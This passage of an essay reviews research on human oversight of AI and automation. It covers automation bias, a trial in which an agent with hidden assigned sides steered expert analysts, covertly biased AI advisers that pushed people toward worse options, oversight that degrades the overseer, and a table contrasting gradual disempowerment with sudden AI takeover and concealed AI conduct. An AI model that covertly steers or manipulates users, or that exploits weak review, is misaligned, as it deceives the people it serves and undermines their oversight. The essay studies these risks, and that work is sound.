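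The Horizon trials support Green's argument, since even judges and juries could not correct a computer record whose faults they could not see. In the Flash Crash, a human reviewer would have been too slow. But Robodebt partly counts against him, because the officers it replaced had prevented many false debts when they could ask employers for evidence that was not in the computer. A human check may be worth keeping if the reviewer has time to find new information, but it adds very little if she can see only what the software shows her.

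Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the people overseeing it can do the job, and wants the public to have a say in the decision. This would catch some bad systems, but Robodebt went through an approval process, and officials misled the people who ran it. An outside reviewer needs the power to see the original documents as well as the agency's account of them.

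The Royal Commission's recommendations would partly achieve this. They include publishing the rules that automated systems follow, giving a public body the power to audit those systems, and legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. The Australian government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

In April 2026 an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that Australia was repeating its mistakes in care for the elderly. An assessor visits an older person and enters her findings into a program, which calculates how much support the person will get. The assessor is the only one who has met the applicant, but she cannot override the result. This process would still satisfy a rule that only required a person to take part.

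## What experiments show about people who supervise AI

A reviewer who is free to overrule a machine still has to notice when it is wrong. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, why this becomes harder as machines improve. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both tasks require practice that the operator no longer gets.

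An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. An operator who has only watched the process for years may control it like a beginner again. This is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability when a machine takes over the work that maintained it. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by hand, which the next generation would never acquire.

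Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. After a long period without trouble, operators stop checking properly, which is how automation bias develops. Companies often buy the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but the operator must still judge whether those decisions are acceptable.

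Later experiments measured how much more often people miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office behaved the same way. If the software got 10% of 10,000 claims wrong, they would miss 160 of its 1,000 mistakes. If it got 1% wrong, they would miss 30 of its 100. The better software would leave far fewer families with a wrong decision, but each mistake it made would be almost twice as likely to get through. It would still be the better choice unless one of the missed mistakes was disastrous.

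Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### Deferring too much and too little

Expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. In one study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with the software, The Transmitter reports. This group was small, but a later experiment found a similar effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images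 correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

Doctors can also trust software too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two thirds of the radiologists who took part. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their results on average, partly because they often overrode its high-confidence predictions. Bainbridge had cited a similar result from 1980, in which operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer only added to their work.

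So people do not always follow a machine's advice. The radiologists who overrode a tool that outperformed them kept effective control of the diagnosis, but some of their patients were probably worse off as a result.

### The Anthropic trial

Many decisions have no definite right answer, unlike whether a mammogram shows a cancer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people often assume experts will keep making these decisions themselves while AI does the routine work. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of that assumption.

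Researchers asked 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for farmers, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to make four choices.

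| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | A direct comparison, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | All members |
| How to weight them | Equally | By how much they produce |

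A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side.

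The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trial's main measure was how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If 86% follow the agent whichever option it favours, they choose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% when it favours the alternative, which gives the reported effect of 72 percentage points.

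The effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points. If the agent's side had made no difference, a result at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The agent's side may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. That effect was 23 points but even less certain.

However, the agent had already influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. Each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. In an additional analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service just from the sides the agent took on those four choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could ignore the agent's advice about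 the service and still reach the conclusion that the coin flips had made likely.

Among analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when it disagreed with them and about 7% switched when it agreed. These figures probably come from a few dozen decisions at most, because the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions.

### Whose idea was it?

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

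The 15% figure doesn't prove that the other analysts were unaware of that influence. If an analyst is asked why she measured yield per hectare, she will naturally give a reason, wherever she first heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues also leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they simply went along with it. But a manager who read only the written explanations could not have known how much of the judgment came from the agent.

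People also have trouble seeing such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the prices on property listings. Experienced estate agents' valuations stayed as close to those prices as students' valuations did, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The students admitted the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

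### Fewer mistakes with the agent

The analysts who used Claude Code were faster and made fewer serious mistakes than a smaller group who worked without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in the method or code of 55% of the analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without it.

Only 11 people worked without AI, so 55% is about six analyses. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), those 11 had chosen not to use it. They may have been less skilled or less careful from the start, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the agent. But if at least half of it did, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would end up with a lot of bad code.

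### What the analysts lost

With fifty participants, the study could detect an effect of 72 points but could not settle whether an effect of 17 points is real. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they cannot pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration is unlikely to explain the main finding, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline ones.

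The task was also artificial. The data were synthetic, the analysts knew little about farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A cooperative's own analyst might know that its members are short of money rather than land, which would give them a reason to argue with the agent about what to measure. The agent had instructions to take a side, which could make it more one-sided than usual. But KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so agents strongly favor some options even when nobody tells them to.

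The trial is hard to interpret mainly because neither option was wrong. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally sound loses little by using the one her assistant suggests, and can save her attention for real mistakes. People take advice from colleagues in the same way. No group in the trial worked with a human adviser, so it is unclear whether 86% is unusually high.

The trial is evidence that people can delegate more judgment than they realise, and that a person's signature on a decision is poor proof that they formed their own opinion. It is not evidence that the analysts had lost the ability to decide for themselves. They were free to choose the other option, but on 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many might have chosen differently if the agent had presented the best case for each side. Some of the control they gave up went to the researchers,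 who wrote the agent's instructions.

The effect could matter more when many people consult the same model. Suppose ten teams each choose between two sound methods. If they choose independently and at random, all ten will agree about once in 500 times. If they all use a model that prefers one method, and each follows it 86% of the time, all ten will agree about 22% of the time. A reader might mistake that agreement for ten independent confirmations. According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

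The benefits office makes similar choices. A grown son may sleep at his mother's flat three nights a week, and caseworkers can reasonably disagree about whether he belongs to her household. If the software always counts such sons as household members, hundreds of families may receive less money without any mistake that an auditor could find.

### Advice with a hidden aim

People also follow advice when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in *PNAS* in September 2026. They asked 233 people to rate four options in ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. One option was best for the situation. The participants then consulted an AI adviser, which was either neutral or secretly instructed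 to promote an inferior option, and rated the options again.

The secretly biased advisers multiplied people's odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20% of people preferred it at first, multiplying the odds by five would raise that to 56%. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet 76% to 87% of the people who had a biased adviser called it helpful.

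Sabour and colleagues also gave one of the biased advisers established influence tactics, but this did not reliably increase its effect, so training people to spot manipulative language may offer limited protection. Some participants noticed a possible ulterior motive without prompting. The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles, so the effect could be smaller in practice. Even so, an office that judged its software by how much caseworkers liked it would learn little about whose interests the software served.

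### Learning with AI's help

New caseworkers may never learn to decide claims if the software does it for them from their first day. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested something similar in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, two tasks using a Python library they did not know. Only some could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill programmers would need to supervise a programming agent.

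How people use the assistant seems to matter. Programmers who asked it to explain things generally did better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked more questions. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that tested this difference directly, with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students given an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but then 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the later harm.

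Both trials tested people who had not yet learned the skill, and their results support Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators. The Turkish trial also suggests that software design can prevent much of the damage. Evidence that trained professionals lose existing skills comes mostly from records of their work, including in hospitals.

### Deciding first

Reviewers can protect themselves from anchoring by forming a view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing its suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who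 enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

This remedy may have only a limited effect. In the Anthropic trial, 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. But they had not necessarily studied the question or written down their reasons, so people who commit more deliberately might switch less often.

It also takes time. The caseworker with 120 recommendations a day has four minutes for each. If she first decides 12 of the claims on her own, at twenty minutes each, the office gets 12 independent decisions it can use to check the software. But those decisions take half her day, which leaves just over two minutes for each of the other 108 families.

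People can also influence the result before the agent starts. The software developers described in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) revise plans with their agents and suggest solutions early to steer the agents away from problems. In an experiment from *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent analysed whether an exposure affected the rate of a disease. Its conclusions differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the framing matched what the model already tended to believe. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. Someone had to know enough statistics to write these instructions.

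### Designing the work around the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to follow its plans, judge its actions and approve its requests faster than anyone can think about them. She tires, approves more readily, and gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge. The agent's developers may also use her approvals to train it. If she approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce more of that, which would weaken her checks further.

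This loop could weaken oversight without anyone intending it, but it is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no trial. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who use AI rather than people whose job is to oversee it, and some comes from personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge the results, while someone supervising an agent has to authorise its actions as it works. This difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out.

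They propose six groups of remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Group | An example at the benefits office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The caseworker records her decision before she sees the software's | Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance |
| Choosing what people review | Only certain decisions need her approval | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
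| Monitoring the reviewer | The office plants wrong recommendations and counts how many she catches | Indirect, from experiments with luggage images |
| Training | She regularly decides claims without the software | Bainbridge recommended similar practice, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Workload | She takes breaks and changes tasks | Indirect, from older experiments on attention |
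| Job design | The office drops its targets for the number of approvals | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |

Planting mistakes is called a *seeded-error test*. If the office plants 50 wrong recommendations in a month and caseworkers catch 30, it can estimate that they catch about 60% of such mistakes, give or take 14 points. The test might also keep caseworkers alert. In later experiments with luggage images, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right. This reduced the number of missed targets, although false alarms increased.

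Bainbridge thought designers shouldn't make a computer fail more often just to keep operators attentive, because the operators would stop trusting it. The office could reduce this loss of trust by telling caseworkers about the test in advance and showing them each planted mistake afterwards. It would also have to keep planted mistakes from reaching families. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance instead of improving oversight.

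Two of their monitoring ideas are new and untested. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when more is at stake, since someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer gets tired.

A seeded-error test cannot detect the kind of influence that Herdağdelen and colleagues found, because the test needs a wrong answer for the reviewer to catch. The office could copy their method to measure how much the software sways decisions about who belongs to a household. It could take closed cases that could be read two ways, randomly choose which reading the software recommends, and count how often caseworkers follow the recommendation.

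## What records of everyday AI use show

In most of these experiments, people had little to lose by following bad advice. AI companies and employers also hold records of what people do on ordinary days, when their own relationships, code and patients are at stake. These records cover far more people over a longer time. But people were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in behavior that shows up in the records could have several causes.

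### Users who let a chatbot decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had worked on the original paper about gradual disempowerment. This study is about something narrower, which the researchers call *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered in this sense if she has false beliefs, makes judgments that do not reflect her own values, or acts against those values.

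| Type | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | A user relies on Claude to settle moral questions, such as whether her partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user has Claude make his personal decisions and write his messages, which he sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

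These rates, from Anthropic's summary of the study, count conversations that could have such an effect. The researchers usually could not tell what a user valued or did next. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a lover or relative a message Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The true numbers may be higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to report it.

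Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would also have come within one level on all but the severe ones. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate their count. The study counted about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion. If the model had wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, nearly half of those cases would be mistakes.

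The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down because Anthropic keeps these longer than others. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so more people asking about their relationships does not fully explain the increase.

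However, the people who rate conversations may have changed. As Claude improved, fewer users would have had reason to complain about failed tasks. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and 400 complaints about failed tasks then disappear. The worrying share rises from 3% to 5%, even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from changes like this.

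Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than conversations in general. Their ratings fell below average when the conversation showed signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard, as it was in the experiment with secretly biased advisers.

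Users' approval may be a poor guide for training too. AI companies often train models with a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering.

Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?" Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, and Sharma and colleagues do not count deference alone as disempowerment. Their results also provide little evidence about control of institutions, because a city's residents could all have accurate beliefs and sound values but no influence over its benefits office.

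### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

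This resembles the role of Narayanan's crane operator, who decides where the load goes. But the measure gives every decision the same weight, and readers can't always tell from a transcript who made a decision. Many of the choices that the agent influenced in Anthropic's randomised trial would look like the analyst's own in a log.

People who seemed to know more about the task delegated more with each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led the agent to take five actions, compared with twelve for an expert's. Anthropic could verify success in 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge, compared with 15% of sessions by novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

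The people who delegated most seem to have been the best at getting what they wanted, which is evidence against treating delegation as a loss of control. The evidence is not conclusive, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a smooth session may have made the user look more expert.

The shares of planning and execution decisions are averages over seven months, so they don't show whether people are starting to hand over the planning as well. Over that period, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimates that the average task became 27% more valuable, based on what freelancers would charge for it. These figures leave out agents that run without a user present, which account for a substantial share of use.

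### Letting an agent act without asking

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user turned this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does after one instruction.)

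Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee the AI, but by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt. But it means users have to make far fewer choices. Step-by-step approval could require ten approvals in a turn with ten actions, while experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

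The difference between new and experienced users may also exaggerate how much individual users changed. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, of whom 75 are cautious and skip approvals in 10% of sessions, and 25 are keen and skip them in 50%. The average is 20%. If all the keen users stay but only 8 of the cautious ones do, the average rises to about 40% without anyone changing their habits.

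How much oversight people lose by skipping approvals depends on how carefully they were checking requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so this rate doesn't show how carefully users checked. It is more informative to plant a dangerous command and see whether people catch it. In Anthropic's tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, in which software rather than the user screens the agent's actions, caught 89%.

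Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of sessions that users approved by hand and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because people who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

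If the test results are right, removing the human check made the agent safer. Users gave up formal control over each action, but they had exercised little control in practice. They now depend on the limits they set in advance and on Anthropic's software. If that software can't catch a certain kind of command, it will miss that kind for every user.

Agents were also working longer without a person, but only in extreme cases. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, then became somewhat shorter. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), even though mistakes in complex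 work are usually harder to spot.

### Automation and collaboration

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into two broad groups. In *automation*, the user hands over a task and takes the result. In *augmentation*, the user works with Claude, for example by revising a draft together or asking for an explanation. The first report, in February 2025, classed 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. By August, automation was slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%. In November, augmentation led again, at 52% to 45%.

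The consumer data show no steady move towards automation. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory between conversations, may have led people to collaborate more with Claude. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, 77% of use was automation in August 2025, but those businesses mostly buy access to automate something.

The balance between automation and collaboration is also a poor measure of how much control people keep. A user who tells Claude to translate a recipe has automated the task and lost nothing that matters to her. A user who spends an hour discussing with Claude whether to leave her husband is collaborating, yet Sharma and colleagues found the most disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships.

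### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

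*Reverts*, which are changes that undo an earlier one, rose in number but fell slightly as a share of all changes. At first sight, this suggests that the company handed most of its programming to AI without any loss of quality.

The review process did change. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how the shares reported by He and colleagues would apply to a company that began with 100 changes.

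| | Before the increase | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes and commented on more changes than before. But nine times as many changes went through without human review, and the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The benefits office in the earlier calculation faced the same problem when its cases doubled every year. This company had hired or reassigned more reviewers, but each still had about twice as much to review.

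Review became thinner for all code as the volume grew, which suggests that workload was a larger cause than automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much. Changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments after He and colleagues adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. The company also chose to let AI approve some changes late in the study.

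The steady revert rate has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may catch as many faults as people did, in which case the company delegated sensibly. Human reviewers may never have caught many. Or the faults may take longer to appear, as a security hole might if nobody attacks it for two years. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage. The revert rate also doesn't measure what reviewers learn by reading each other's code, which they would need to know to maintain it without AI.

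The result may not apply to many other companies, because the company studied paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. The researchers estimated that each developer's own use of AI accounted for roughly a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it AI had caused.

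### Code review in public projects

The evidence from public software projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed roughly level from early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. But this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

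Human review was rarest for contributors classed as "fleet operators", who run many agents. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes. But this group's review rate was already unusually low, at about half, in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. These findings could both be true if reviewers read a smaller share of AI-written changes but spend longer on those they read.

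A review recorded as human may involve little human judgment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that they then handled themselves, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. Most said they checked whether AI comments were valid. But a reader can't tell from a log whether the person named on a comment thought of it herself.

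### Colonoscopies after AI

A study of Polish doctors comes closer to measuring whether people could go back to doing the work without AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

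That would mean finding adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 105, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such deskilling. It also says that differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop. For example, if doctors had used AI mainly for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the rest.

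*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) suggests the opposite for beginners. Doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

A drop in unaided skill would matter less if the AI were always available and more than made up for it. Randomised trials found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this. Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether the doctors' detection rate would recover after a few months without AI. If it did, the clinics could reverse the decline by having doctors work unaided from time to time, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant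 operators.

### How companies reorganise work

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies, describes early uses of generative AI in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. The study dates from April 2026, and EconoTimes drew attention to it that October in *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

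Employees were doing less work by hand and spending more time supervising AI. But EconoTimes reports that the researchers found no consistent change in the skill the employees' jobs required. One reason may be that supervision covers different kinds of jobs. MIT (2026) contrasts well-paid operators in nuclear power with lower-paid people who watch over factory machines. Some of the new AI jobs consist of tedious checking, while others require people to interpret results and find out what went wrong.

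Armstrong and Shah also report early evidence of "mental offloading", in which someone completes a task with AI but does not retain the knowledge involved. They suggest that employers run tests with deliberately planted errors and reward the people who do well. Their sample of companies is small, and probably unusual because they were studying experiments at leading companies. Interviews can show how managers and employees describe their work, but they don't measure how many mistakes employees miss.

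Companies could also lose skills by hiring fewer beginners. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on a larger set of interviews, 66 in total, about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. If the missing recruits are mostly beginners, these companies may have enough experienced supervisors today but too few in fifteen years.

### Delegation, oversight and the way back

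These records are good evidence that people delegate more to AI, at least in programming. The increase at He's company was too large to be a measurement error, and the work people gave Claude Code became more varied and more valuable. The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of work. Most of the usage data come from Anthropic, whose customers include unusually many programmers. Software development came up in about 40% of consumer conversations in one week. Records from a company that sells companion chatbots would be very different.

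The evidence that oversight has weakened is more mixed. Human review clearly became less thorough at He's company, but AI review expanded at the same time, and nobody has shown that the combination misses more faults. The approvals that people gave up in Claude Code seem to have offered little protection. Counting only approvals would suggest a large loss of oversight there, even though the switch to auto mode may have reduced harm.

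Logs also can't show whether a person understood what she approved. At the benefits office, they could record that a caseworker had a file open for ten minutes and signed it, but not whether she spent that time checking the claimant's rent or on the phone.

None of these studies shows an irreversible loss of control. A user who regrets taking Claude's advice can stop asking for it, and the Polish doctors could still perform colonoscopies without AI, even if they found fewer adenomas. He's company could also return to its old standard of review, though this would be expensive because at its new volume it would need about 30% more human reviews, and nearly twice as many with written comments. Most of its developers presumably still remember how to program without AI, but a company founded in 2026 might have no developers who know how.

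## Observations that would tell the paths apart

A company could find out whether its developers can still program without AI by turning the AI off for a week. It would learn more about control from this test than from the share of code AI writes, which can't tell the views in this debate apart because all sides expect it to rise. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to delegate more because competition will force them to, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because AI is useful. People who fear a takeover also expect more delegation, and worry about the access it gives AI systems.

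### What each view predicts

Few of these researchers have quantified their predictions, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments. "Adaptation" is the view that societies will notice problems and correct them.

| What to measure | Gradual path | Sudden path | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors that reviewers catch | Falls for years in many institutions | No firm prediction | Holds steady, or recovers after a fall |
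| Time to detect a fault | Grows | No firm prediction for ordinary faults | Shrinks after scandals |
| Whether an office can work for a week without its system | Fewer offices can each year | Most may be able to until the event | Important offices keep the ability |
| Share of public revenue drawn from human work | Falls, and governments then respond less to voters | Little change before the event | Falls slowly, if at all, and votes keep their force |
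| How often well-founded human objections change outcomes | Less and less often | Little change before the event | As often as before, or more |
| Jumps in AI capability | Not necessary | Large, especially in AI research and hacking | Possible in tests, but slow to change institutions |
| Concealed conduct by AI systems | Not necessary | More common as systems improve, though harder to see | Rare, or found and corrected |

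The sudden path makes few firm predictions about offices, because a system could seize power whether they had been run well or badly. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis makes mostly the same predictions as the gradual path, but it depends especially on whether offices could manage a week without the system. If most could, a blackout would be much less likely to cause the collapse she describes.

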